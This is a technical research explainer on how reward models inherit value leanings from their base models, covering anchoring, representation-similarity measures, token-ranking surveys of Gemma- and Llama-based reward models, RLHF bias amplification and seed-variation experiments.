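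Riggs suggests that most of the reward model's features came from pretraining, but calls this an unsubstantiated hypothesis. Testing it would require comparing the reward model with its starting model, as in the crosscoder experiments. The hypothesis is plausible for features such as those that detect web addresses, which a language model has to recognize to predict internet text.

The reward model's penalty for web addresses, by contrast, probably came from the feedback. A reader of the post counted the dialogue comparisons in which only one response contained "https://". That response was rejected in 940 cases and preferred in 199. The reward model may have inherited its ability to detect web addresses from its starting weights and learned from the comparisons to penalize them.

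### Measuring similarity between representations

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compare two models' whole sets of features, also called representations. CKA subtracts each feature's average, then compares the models' tables of similarities between texts using the same alignment score that Kowsher and Chen calculated for Llama-3-8B. CCA finds a weighted combination of each model's features so that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and researchers often average the correlations.

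The two measures can give very different results. For example, a model might have two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, where only the second predicts preferences.

| Change to the second feature | CKA | Average CCA correlation |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated feature of the same size replaces it | 0.9999 | 0.5 |
| Its values become 100 times larger | 0.02 | 1 |

In the first row, the model has lost all information about preferences, but CKA is almost 1. In the second, CKA is close to 0 even though a new linear head could predict preferences exactly as well as before.

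### Anchoring a reward model to its starting features

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether keeping a reward model's features close to their starting values helps it on unfamiliar data. They trained a small reward model on correct labels, had it label new comparisons, and trained a larger one on those imperfect labels. In one experiment, the small model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the large one was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

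Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the large model and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

Loss = preference loss + λ · D

D is the squared difference between the two models' last-layer features, averaged over the tokens of each response and summed over the two responses in a pair. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model can still change its features, but only if the change improves its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

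The table compares reward models trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human comparisons, using either ordinary training or ANCHOR. The other two datasets contain different kinds of prompts and responses. For the probe results, Le and colleagues froze each finished reward model and trained a new linear head on correct HelpSteer3 labels.

| Measurement | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
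|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ordinary training | 75.74% | 54.42% | 68.69% |
| Reward model, ANCHOR | 77.60% | 61.15% | 71.82% |
| Linear probe, ordinary training | 71.07% | 55.06% | 69.33% |
| Linear probe, ANCHOR | 75.19% | 59.95% | 70.25% |

ANCHOR raised probe accuracy by 4.12 points on HelpSteer3, 4.89 on Anthropic Helpful and 0.92 on UltraFeedback. A linear head could evidently get more information about preferences from its features. Le and colleagues did not report the same probe on the starting model, so some of this information may be new rather than preserved from that model.

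ANCHOR generally kept the features closer to their starting values than ordinary training did, as measured by CKA and CCA. But the model that stayed closest, trained with a penalty strength of λ = 0.01, was less accurate on Anthropic Helpful than the model trained with λ = 0.0001 (58.21% compared with 61.15%). The weaker penalty was the smallest nonzero one that Le and colleagues tried, so the best strength could be lower still.

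Penalizing changes to the weights instead of the features, at the same numerical strength, gave lower accuracy than ANCHOR on Anthropic Helpful (57.1%) but higher accuracy on UltraFeedback (72.9%). Anchoring did not always help. When Le and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR reduced accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 59.39% to 56.82%.

The penalty discourages changes to useful features and to those that support an unwanted bias alike. If the comparisons rarely contradict a bias, anchoring could preserve it while raising overall accuracy. Le and colleagues did not test for this.

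The risk is realistic because the same starting weights can contain both moral knowledge and bias. Alizadeh and colleagues found moral knowledge in pretrained models that also made errors on about 12% of statements about the rights of people from different social groups. Labels from the coherence search reduced the error rate to 4.1%, so the models contained information that could correct many of their biased answers. Anchoring a reward model to such weights could preserve that information, but the model would still have to learn to use it from the comparisons.

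## Value differences among released reward models

If reward models keep many of their base models' features, reward models built on the same base model should share leanings that others lack. Researchers can look for this pattern in released reward models, but these differ in more than their base model, so a difference between groups with different base models can have other causes.

### Exhaustive token search

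The rankings of "Love" and "Freedom" came from exhaustive token search, a method Christian and colleagues introduced in 2025. The reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as an answer to one question, about 256,000 tokens for a Gemma-based model and about 128,000 for a Llama-based one. This gives a complete ranking of one-token answers, without the random variation that comes from sampling a chatbot's replies.

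The ten models came from RewardBench, a public leaderboard that tests how often reward models give the better of two responses the higher score. Nine were among the top twenty, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion weights. Four were built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3.

Every pair of models ranked the tokens somewhat alike, but some pairs agreed much more than others. Christian and colleagues (2026) report that the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in these rank differences.

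That figure comes from considering the base model alone. When the 2025 analysis also included the models' developers, sizes and RewardBench ranks, RewardBench rank accounted for nearly all the explained variance in similarity, and the effect of the base model was no longer significant at the 5% level. In the best-fitting version, the coefficient was 0.69 for similarity in rank and 0.05 for sharing a base model.

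However, models from the same family tended to have similar ranks. The three largest Gemma-based models ranked second, third and fifth, and the Llama-based models all ranked between tenth and twentieth. The 27% may therefore include the effects of other things that models in a family share, while the coefficient of 0.05 may hide part of the base model's effect. Ten models are too few to separate the effects of rank and family.

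The contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" is also more extreme than most. All four Gemma-based models ranked a form of "love" first, but so did four of the six Llama-based models. Of the other two, one ranked "LIFE" first and the other "freedom". A fair test of the two families needs to compare how they rank many words, on more than one question.

### Agency and communion in ten reward models

The 2026 survey covered the same ten models but used two dictionaries that psychologists had compiled to study values in language. The Big Two dictionary lists words for agency, such as "success", and for communion, such as "friends". The Moral Foundations Dictionary covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Christian and colleagues used each model to score 263 words from the first and 2,040 from the second as answers to 54 questions. Half the questions asked for the best thing and half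 for the worst, in varied wordings. For each model and question, they calculated the median rank of the words in each category.

The table shows which family ranked each category higher.

| Category | "Best thing" questions | "Worst thing" questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama | Gemma |
| Communion | Gemma | Llama |
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
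| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |
| Fairness | Llama | No significant difference |

On negative questions, such as the one about "the worst thing ever", the order reversed for agency, communion and care, as it should if the models treat these things as more or less good. If Gemma-based models gave communion words high scores whatever the question, they would have ranked them higher on these questions too.

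For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the order stayed the same. A model that values authority more should be less inclined to call it the worst thing in the world, so these differences may have little to do with values. The 2025 study found that some tokens, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well as answers to both kinds of question. If models tend to score certain words highly whichever question is asked, that could produce the same pattern here.

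The differences in agency and communion had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, so the families overlap considerably. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If both groups follow a bell curve, a d of 0.40 means a random value from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

The difference is easier to see among the ten highest-scoring tokens, which matter most when training pushes a chatbot towards high scores. For Gemma-based models, an average of 5 of the 10 were communion words and none were agency words. For Llama-based models, an average of 3.67 were communion words and 2.33 were agency words. Communion words outnumbered agency words in both families, so the Llama-based models favored agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones.

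The significance tests probably overstate how far these results apply to other models. There are only 210 ways to choose which four of the ten models are Gemma-based, so a permutation test that reassigned whole models could not give a p-value below 1/210, or about 0.005. The survey reports several p-values below 0.001, so its tests presumably counted answers to different questions as separate observations. Those questions were all rewordings of the same two, and adding more of them doesn't make up for having only ten models.

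### Tracing the difference to word probabilities

If the base models are the source, the same leanings should appear before preference training. Christian and colleagues therefore used the next-token probabilities of the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B to rank 82 agency and communion nouns, each a single token in both vocabularies. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the order again reversed for negative questions.

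The pretrained versions showed the same pattern, so the difference probably did not begin with the human feedback or example answers used in instruction tuning.

The match does not show how the leaning reached the reward models, which no longer have the layer that produced these probabilities. With only two families, the base and reward models would also lean the same way half the time by chance.

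### The mixture-weighted log-ratio

The dictionaries cover only words that psychologists chose in advance, so Christian and colleagues used the formula behind DPO's implicit reward to compare the language models across all their shared tokens. Any language model can be treated as the result of training another one against some reward. For a given question, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is proportional to log q − log p, plus a constant, where p is the probability Gemma gives a token and q is the probability Llama gives it.

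This difference can be very large for tokens that neither model would ever write. If p is one in a trillion and q is one in a hundred million, log q − log p is 9.2. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities:

MWLR = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

The result is the mixture-weighted log-ratio, or MWLR. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 5% and Llama gives it 40%. The log difference is log 8, or 2.08, and the average probability is 0.225, so the score is their product, 0.47. The token that neither model would write scores about 0.00000005.

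On the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" scored 0.504, the highest of 85,517 shared tokens. "Love" scored −0.386, the second lowest, above only a formatting mark for bold text.

Christian and colleagues then compared each of seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion weights) with each of three Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion). In all 21 pairings, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", which was always among the two lowest-scoring tokens. "Freedom" was among the highest-scoring tokens in 17 pairings.

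The gap between the two words generally grew with model size. Against Llama 3.2 3B, for example, "Love" scored −0.386 for the smallest Gemma model and −0.644 for the largest. Larger models may not have stronger leanings, though, because the score also depends on how much probability a model gives its top answer. If Llama gives "Love" a probability of 40%, the score is −0.38 when Gemma gives it 77% and −0.64 when Gemma gives it 100%. "Love" would be the top answer for both Gemma models in this example, and for Llama too if no other answer were more probable.

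To validate the measure, Christian and colleagues created a known difference between two models by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B to answer positive questions with ten words related to authority, including "obedience" and "hierarchy". They then used eight candidate measures to compare the fine-tuned model with the original on nine questions left out of training.

When the questions had the same format as in training, four measures, including the MWLR, placed all ten words in the top ten. Without that format, the MWLR and one other measure did best. Christian and colleagues chose the MWLR because swapping the two models changes only the sign of the score. Among the moral-foundations categories, only the one they had manipulated had a nonzero score.

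The test shows that the MWLR can detect a strong, deliberately created difference in one-word answers, but not that the same difference would affect longer replies.

### Family, size and developer

The ten reward models came from five developers, listed here by their leaderboard names. The table gives each model's size in billions of weights.

| Developer | Gemma-based | Llama-based |
|---|---|---|
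| Skywork | 27, 27 | 8 |
| nicolinho | 27 | 8 |
| Ray2333 | 2 | 8, 3 |
| LxzGordon | None | 8 |
| RLHFlow | None | 8 |

The comparison between families is mostly between models of 27 billion weights and models of 8 billion or fewer, so size could explain the difference. The 21 pairings of language models make this less likely, because they include Llama models larger than any of the Gemma models and still show the same difference. But size could still affect what a reward model learns from preference comparisons.

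The closest match in size among the reward models is Ray2333's pair, with 2 and 3 billion weights, which produced the original contrast between "Love" and "Freedom". This is only one pair, and its training method may preserve more of the base model than usual.

The developers' choices are a smaller concern. Three of the five developers released models from both families, so differences between developers can't easily explain the whole pattern. They also can't explain the word probabilities, because Google and Meta trained the language models before these developers used them. However, a developer may have used different comparisons or settings for each of its models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with the same data and settings.

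With 54 wordings, one odd phrase is unlikely to have produced the result. Christian and colleagues also reanalyzed the full token rankings from 2025, which include verbs and adjectives. They found similar trends for agency, communion, authority and sanctity, but two questions gave them too little data for a statistical test.

It is less clear whether the difference extends beyond one-word answers. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues looked for longer high-scoring answers by repeatedly replacing tokens to raise the score. One of the highest-scoring short sequences contained "LOVE", consistent with the single-token results. But they ran the short searches on the small Gemma-based model, so the results can't show whether Gemma-based and Llama-based models differ on longer answers. A difference in one-word scores could also be too small to matter when one full reply is clearly more helpful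 than another.

### From reward model to chatbot

A base model's leaning can reach a chatbot through the KL penalty as well as through the reward model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the penalty passes on bias even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

For example, suppose people are evenly split between "freedom" and "love", but the starting model chooses "freedom" 60% of the time when it gives one of these answers. A perfect reward model would score the two words equally, so training would leave their relative probabilities unchanged and the chatbot would still choose "freedom" 60% of the time.

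Now suppose the reward model inherited the same leaning and predicts that 60% of people prefer "freedom". The starting model and the reward model each favor "freedom" by odds of 1.5 to 1. With a penalty strength of β = 1, these odds multiply to 2.25 to 1, and the chatbot chooses "freedom" 69% of the time. With β = 0.5, the reward counts twice as much, and that share rises to 77%.

Xiao and colleagues also describe an extreme case called preference collapse, in which a chatbot almost completely ignores minority preferences. If 51% of people prefer one answer and training maximizes the reward with no penalty, the chatbot will always give that answer.

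The proposed remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that favors varied responses and is chosen to make the chatbot's probabilities match the reward model's predictions. In experiments, a version of this method reduced the mismatch by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B, a smaller model.

The remedy removes the starting model's direct influence but leaves any bias in the reward model. In the example with two biased models, β = 1 and people split 50/50, it would lower the share of "freedom" from 69% to 60%.

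The two leanings add up only if they point in the same direction. A chatbot built on Gemma and trained against a Llama-based reward model could end up with a weaker leaning than either. But developers have a reason to use the same base model for both. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, cite earlier work which found that RLHF works better with a shared base model, and that reward models rank responses from their own base model's lineage slightly higher on average.

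Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for a related effect, a preference for or against the style of particular language models. For 4,800 responses, they measured how much more probable each response was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the response's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude, or about 1% of the variance in reward ranks. For individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, or 4% to 16% of the variance. These preferences could come from the preference datasets rather than the base model, since responses written by the same language models are common in those datasets.

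### Opinions and biases that reward models share

Reward models built on different base models can also share leanings. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven released reward models with the opinions of 60 demographic groups in US surveys. Each model scored every answer to 493 questions. Elle converted the scores into probabilities and measured how closely they matched each group's answers, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match).

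The models differed in how well they matched people overall, with scores against all respondents ranging from 0.732 to 0.930 on a second dataset, PRISM. But the groups they matched best were largely the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the US surveys. They were closest to people from the American South with less formal education. Adding a description of a group to the prompt did not reliably bring a model closer to that group's opinions.

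Part of this agreement may come from how Elle converted scores into probabilities. Suppose a group is evenly divided between two answers. A reward model that scores the first answer 0.2 higher gives it a probability of 55%, while one that scores it 2 higher gives it 88%. Both models prefer the same answer, but the first seems much closer to the group. Models with small score differences would all seem closest to groups whose members disagree. This would fit Elle's finding that people with more extreme political views were among the worst matched.

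The models agreed less on stereotypes. Some preferred stereotyped sentences, while others showed little preference. The seven models differed in both their base models and their feedback, so Elle's results can't show where the shared or differing leanings came from.

In 2025, Christian and colleagues also compared their ten models with about 1.8 million choices by visitors to EloEverything, a website where people rank people, things and concepts from Wikipedia. On average, two reward models agreed on the order of about 78% of pairs of items, while a model and the visitors agreed on about 65%. The visitors ranked "Universe" first out of about 7,500 items, while the models ranked it 320th on average. The visitors saw pictures and were not a representative sample, so these differences are not necessarily errors by the models. But they show that Llama-based and Gemma-based models have much in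 common that a comparison of the two families would miss.

In eight of the ten models, more common English words scored higher as answers to the "greatest thing" question. Positive words tend to be more common, but the effect remained in five models after Christian and colleagues accounted for this. They suggest that this preference for common words comes from the base models, which learn how common words are by predicting text. If so, all the reward models inherited it, and comparing families would underestimate the total influence of pretraining.

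Fein and colleagues found other shared biases. All five of their reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer stated with uncertainty. All five also sometimes sided with a user who suggested a wrong answer, even on questions they had judged correctly without the suggestion.

Three of the five reward models came from the same Skywork training process but had different base models, which allows a rough comparison. The table's last column shows the correlation between the confidence level (low, medium or high) that a reward model preferred in a correct answer and whether the model had picked that answer as the best one. A higher value is better.

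| Developer | Base model | Sided with a wrong user | Confidence correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 0.35 |
| Skywork | Qwen3 8B | 24% | 0.18 |
| Skywork | Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 0.07 |
| Allen AI | Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 0.27 |
| OpenAssistant | DeBERTa v3 large | 63% | 0.00 |

The two Skywork models with 8 billion weights, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen, differ by 7 percentage points on siding with users. The two models built on Llama 3.1 8B, which come from different developers, differ by 27 points, so the developer's training seems to matter more here than the choice between Llama and Qwen. For the confidence correlation, the base model seems to matter more, since changing it makes a difference of 0.17, compared with 0.08 for changing the developer. Each comparison uses only one pair of models, and the percentages cover different questions for each model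 because Fein and colleagues kept only those it could answer.

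## Training on the same feedback from different base models

To rule out differences in developers' data and settings as the cause, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, using the same feedback and settings for both. The difference in values appeared again, though it shrank during training and with more feedback. The runs don't show why some of it remained.

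### Llama and Gemma with identical training

The feedback came from two datasets that don't overlap. Skywork v0.2 has about 77,000 comparisons. Unified Feedback has about 850,000, from which Christian and colleagues took subsets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000. Every run used the Bradley-Terry loss, two passes through the data, 16 comparisons per step, a learning rate of 0.00001 and rank-32 LoRA. Every 1,000 steps, they saved the model and had it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the "greatest thing" question.

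In the Skywork runs, the Llama-based model ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based model did, and the Gemma-based model ranked communion words higher. The gap was widest at the first saved version, narrowed until about step 4,000, and then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578.

By step 4,000, most of each model's overall token ranking was also settled. Roughly 88% of token pairs were already in their final order for the Llama-based model, and 93% for the Gemma-based one. Kendall's τ (the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders) between the step 4,000 ranking and the final one was about 0.75 for the Llama-based model and 0.85 for the Gemma-based one.

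The models' word ratings moved towards each other. Between the first and last saved versions, the Gemma-based model came to rate agency words such as "choice" higher and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower. The Llama-based model came to rate "marriages" and "families" higher and "accuracy" and "decision" lower.

The remaining gap is in how whole categories of words rank, and it doesn't necessarily appear among the highest-scoring tokens. The top five tokens of the finished Llama-based model included "LOVE", and those of the Gemma-based model included "Wonder" and "Possibility". We therefore can't infer from the category gap alone how much chatbots trained against these models would differ.

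### How the gap forms

The gap was widest at the first saved version, a tenth of the way through training, when each model had already learned from 16,000 comparisons. Any gap at step 0 would partly reflect the new head's random weights.

The most likely explanation is that the gap formed, or at least its direction was set, in those first 1,000 steps. That would fit the kernel formula, in which the same labels can raise the scores of different words in models with different inherited features. Comparing the models at steps 0, 10 and 100 would test this.

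Christian and colleagues fixed the random seeds and report no runs with other seeds. If every Llama run used the same seed to initialize the new head, a quirk of that head could have recurred in all of them. But such a quirk would match both the base models' word probabilities and the ten released reward models only by coincidence.

### More feedback, and a third base model

The choice of dataset had little effect on the final gap, but the number of comparisons mattered. Christian and colleagues conclude that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 comparisons or more. Only one of their dataset sizes, 106,000, was that large, so the threshold is a rough estimate.

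Runs with more comparisons also trained for longer, from about 1,600 steps for the smallest to about 13,000 for the largest. The effect of the added information therefore can't be separated from the effect of longer training.

The timing of the Skywork plateau suggests that new comparisons matter. The gap narrowed during the first pass through the dataset, which takes 4,789 steps, and levelled off shortly before the models began repeating comparisons. A falling learning rate may also have contributed to the plateau. Christian and colleagues apparently adapted their code from Yang and colleagues, whose recipe lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve. On that schedule, the steps before 4,000 would account for about 70% of the learning rate summed over the whole run. The plateau is therefore weak evidence that further feedback could not have closed the gap.

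As an exploratory test, Christian and colleagues also trained a reward model on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap did not narrow during Skywork training and, if anything, widened. Even with 106,000 comparisons, it still differed from both other models. Feedback that simply wore away a starting bias should have shrunk the gap, so it seems more likely that the same comparisons kept pushing the models' scores in different directions.

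The models that Yang and colleagues trained with the old token-predicting layer still attached showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training loss was

Loss = (1 − α) · preference loss + α · text-generation loss

with α set to 0.01 by default. In the simplest version, the second term is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the chosen response. This term may help the base model's leanings last, but these models also learned from a different mixture of data. Training both base models on the same comparisons with and without the term would settle it.

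### Why the gap might last

Christian and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates biases "that cannot be readily overcome via preference modeling". The reported settings leave open two other explanations for why the biases persisted, neither of which the runs tested. All their own runs used LoRA at one low learning rate, so training may have changed the models too little to overcome the biases. The preference comparisons may also contain little information about words like "freedom" and "family".

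The learning rate was low even for LoRA. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA is roughly ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Dividing the Skywork rate by ten to adjust for this gives 0.000001, about a ninth of the peak rate for OpenAI's reward model. However, the Skywork runs took about 19 times as many steps. With the same adjustment and the cosine schedule, their learning rate summed over all steps is nearly twice OpenAI's total. This rough estimate ignores the difference in batch size, but it makes severe undertraining seem less likely.

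Results from Yang and colleagues support this. They used the same learning rate and LoRA rank to train reward models on Unified Feedback, starting from an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion weights. With 40,000 comparisons, accuracy on held-out pairs was 68.8%, compared with 63.9% for a frozen backbone with a nonlinear head. With 400,000, it rose to 72.1%, while the frozen version's accuracy was 63.8%. Evidently, training with these settings changes the features enough to improve accuracy, and 106,000 comparisons from this dataset are too few to get the full improvement.

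The content of the feedback is a stronger reason for doubt. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the Skywork data with about 82,000 comparisons. Nearly three quarters of them are between responses written by Llama models. About half of these concern mathematics, and another 14% concern coding. Fewer than 8% concern advice, where a preference for independence or for relationships might affect which response is chosen.

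The feedback is also not neutral between base models. In those same comparisons between Llama responses, the winner was the response that ArmoRM scored higher, and ArmoRM is a Llama-based reward model and one of the ten in the survey of released models. People labeled only about 17% of the full dataset. Some of what looks like the effect of feedback could therefore be values that another reward model inherited from its base model. The similar results with Unified Feedback suggest that this did not cause the gap, but it makes using the same feedback a weaker control than it seems.

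Three changes to the runs, each made for both base models, would help to separate the explanations:

| Change | What it would suggest if the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Use the same comparisons with higher LoRA learning rates, and with full fine-tuning | The original training moved the models too little |
| Repeat 13,000 comparisons for 13,000 steps | Longer training matters more than new comparisons |
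| Add a few hundred comparisons between replies that favor agency and replies that favor communion | The original comparisons contained too little information about these values |

The models would have to stay equally accurate on held-out comparisons, since a high enough learning rate could close the gap just by damaging the features. The test words should also be absent from the added comparisons. If the gap remained after all three changes, that would be much better evidence that inherited features resist feedback.

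### A test of politeness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied both the base model and the feedback in one experiment in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*. They trained response-writing language models, not reward models, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The feedback came from either UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that emphasizes truthfulness and following instructions, or HH-RLHF, which contains Anthropic's human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The training algorithm was either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model. Each of the eight combinations had one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses and one pass of preference training.

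The test describes an awkward situation. Someone has baked a cake and asks how it tasted. The language model learns how many stars, from one to five, the speaker would really give the cake, and picks one of eight replies, such as "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues then fitted a cognitive model, a mathematical account of how people make such choices. In this account, each reply u has a total utility:

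U(u) = ω_inf · U_inf(u) + ω_soc · U_soc(u) + ω_pre · U_pre(u)

- Informational utility, U_inf, is the log of the probability that a listener would give to the true rating after hearing the reply.
- Social utility, U_soc, is the rating that the listener would expect, so flattering replies score higher.
- Presentational utility, U_pre, is higher when the reply makes the speaker seem to have the intended balance of honesty and kindness. That balance, φ, runs from 0 (only kind) to 1 (only informative).

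The probability of choosing a reply is proportional to e^(αU), where α measures how consistently the speaker picks the reply with the highest U. The fitting procedure finds the weights ω, the balance φ and the α that best explain a language model's choices.

For example, suppose the cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" thinks there is an 80% chance of one star and a 20% chance of two, for an average of 1.2. A listener who hears "not amazing" thinks one to four stars are equally likely, for an average of 2.5. If the speaker puts a weight of 0.7 on information and 0.3 on the social term, the utility of "terrible" is 0.7 × log 0.8 + 0.3 × 1.2, or 0.20, and the utility of "not amazing" is −0.22. With only these two replies available and α = 1, the speaker says "terrible" 60% of the time. Swapping the weights raises the utilities to 0.77 for "terrible" and 1.33 for "not amazing",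 and the speaker says "not amazing" 64% of the time.

Qwen gave more weight to information and less to presentation than Llama did, with either dataset and either algorithm. It also generally ended with less weight on the social term. As expected, UltraFeedback led to more weight on information and HH-RLHF to more on the social term. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of preference training. According to Murthy and colleagues, the dataset changed the path set by the base model but did not make the two models converge, and the base model may have an "outsized impact". They base this on the training curves and don't report a test comparing the size of the base model's effect with the dataset's.

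One PPO result goes against the general pattern. After DPO, φ was almost 1 for Qwen with both datasets and lower for Llama. After PPO, it was about 0.7 in all four combinations of base model and dataset, so training had removed most of the difference between the base models on this measure. Every PPO run used ArmoRM as its reward model, whichever dataset supplied the rest of the training. A shared reward can evidently bring different base models to about the same φ. Because the reward model stayed the same, the PPO runs barely tested the effect of changing the feedback.

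Murthy and colleagues point out that supervised fine-tuning on the same responses may have reduced the differences between base models before preference training began. The true effect of the base model could therefore be larger than their curves show.

These results are also a reason not to describe a base model as having a single character. Christian and colleagues' Qwen-based reward model favored communion, which concerns relationships, more than the Llama-based one, but in the politeness test Qwen gave less weight than Llama to making the listener feel good. The findings don't contradict each other, since the models differ in size and one experiment scored words while the other scored choices between replies, but neither finding could have been predicted from the other.

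### Starting from different stages of one lineage

Both experiments started from instruction-tuned models, so they can't show how much of the inheritance comes from pretraining. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several stages of the Llama 3.1 8B lineage. Meta turned the pretrained model into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and Allen AI separately turned it into Tulu 3 through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

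The reward models in the table all learned from the same combined set of about 350,000 comparisons. Their scores come from a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six areas. In most areas, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Starting checkpoint | Average | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 64.9 | 82.7 | 54.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | 68.2 | 89.8 | 60.6 |
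| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 68.7 | 86.0 | 64.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 68.7 | 86.4 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 89.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained | 68.2 | 83.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 79.8 | 87.6 |

Starting from Llama Instruct instead of pretrained Llama raised the average by 7.9 points, while starting from Qwen Instruct instead of Llama Instruct changed it by only 0.5. A reward model thus retains effects of its starting model's instruction tuning, even after training on hundreds of thousands of further comparisons.

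The safety scores of the reward models built on the Instruct versions of Llama and Qwen differ by 9.8 points, while those of the reward models built on the pretrained versions differ by only 0.4. Most of the larger gap therefore seems to come from what Meta and Alibaba did after pretraining. An auditor who compared only the Instruct-based reward models could easily mistake it for a general difference between Llama and Qwen. Each row is the best of several runs with different settings, so small differences may mean little.

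The "ties" area is the closest to the "greatest thing" question. Its questions, such as naming a color of the rainbow, have several correct answers. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and doesn't strongly favor one correct answer over another. Instruction tuning raised this score by 22.3 points for Llama and 16.5 for Qwen, so arbitrary preferences among short answers may depend heavily on it. But Gemma and Llama already had their leanings on agency and communion before instruction tuning. Repeating Christian and colleagues' training from the pretrained versions would show how much instruction tuning adds.

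Malik and colleagues also trained some of the same base models separately on each half of the combined data, Allen AI's Tulu comparisons and the Skywork comparisons.

| Base model | Feedback | Safety | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 86.7 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork | 92.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu | 78.4 | 69.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Skywork | 83.6 | 60.6 |

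For safety, changing the base model made a difference of about 8 points, and changing the feedback made a difference of about 5. For factuality, changing the feedback made a larger difference (8.5 to 12.9 points) than changing the base model (1.9 to 6.3). Which has more influence depends on what is measured, so Murthy and colleagues' conclusion may not extend beyond politeness.

These scores measure accuracy, not values. Malik and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to measuring preference, in which reward models ranked full responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. The reward models slightly preferred responses from their own base model's lineage whether they were trained on the Tulu or the Skywork feedback, so inheritance is not confined to one-word answers. Training on the Tulu comparisons also increased the preference for Tulu's responses.

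Reward models built on different base models still differ when trained on much larger datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models built on Llama and Qwen3 and trained on the same 26 million comparisons. On Malik and colleagues' benchmark, the Llama 3.1 8B version averaged 84.1 and the Qwen3 8B version averaged 78.4. For following precise instructions, they scored 66.3 and 50.0. Scoring the agency and communion words with these models would extend the comparison between Llama and Qwen to about 245 times as much feedback as Christian and colleagues used in their largest run.

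## Changing only the random seed of pretraining

Comparing reward models built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen can't show whether their differences come from architecture, pretraining text or developer. Researchers can hold all three constant by pretraining the same network several times with different random seeds. If the same feedback then produces different reward models, the difference comes from chance. That difference is also a baseline for comparing families, because a gap between one Llama model and one Gemma model means little if two pretraining runs of the same model would differ by as much.

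### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the original experiment with their five pretrained copies of T5 at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights). Each copy learned from a different random sample of C4, a large collection of web text. They fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

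Two of the tasks used human comparisons, one of summaries of Reddit posts and the other of an assistant's replies. The third used labels on single examples to train the models to judge whether a summary was consistent with its source. The table shows the average accuracy of the 25 models on held-out data, with the standard deviation.

| Model size | Reddit summaries | Assistant replies | Factual consistency |
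|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 86.7% ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 88.3% ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 91.3% ± 0.5 |

Accuracy barely varied, but equally accurate models can still make different choices. A model with 69.3% accuracy gets 30.7% of the comparisons wrong, so two such models could disagree on anywhere from 0% of comparisons, if they make the same mistakes, to 61.4%, if they have no mistakes in common.

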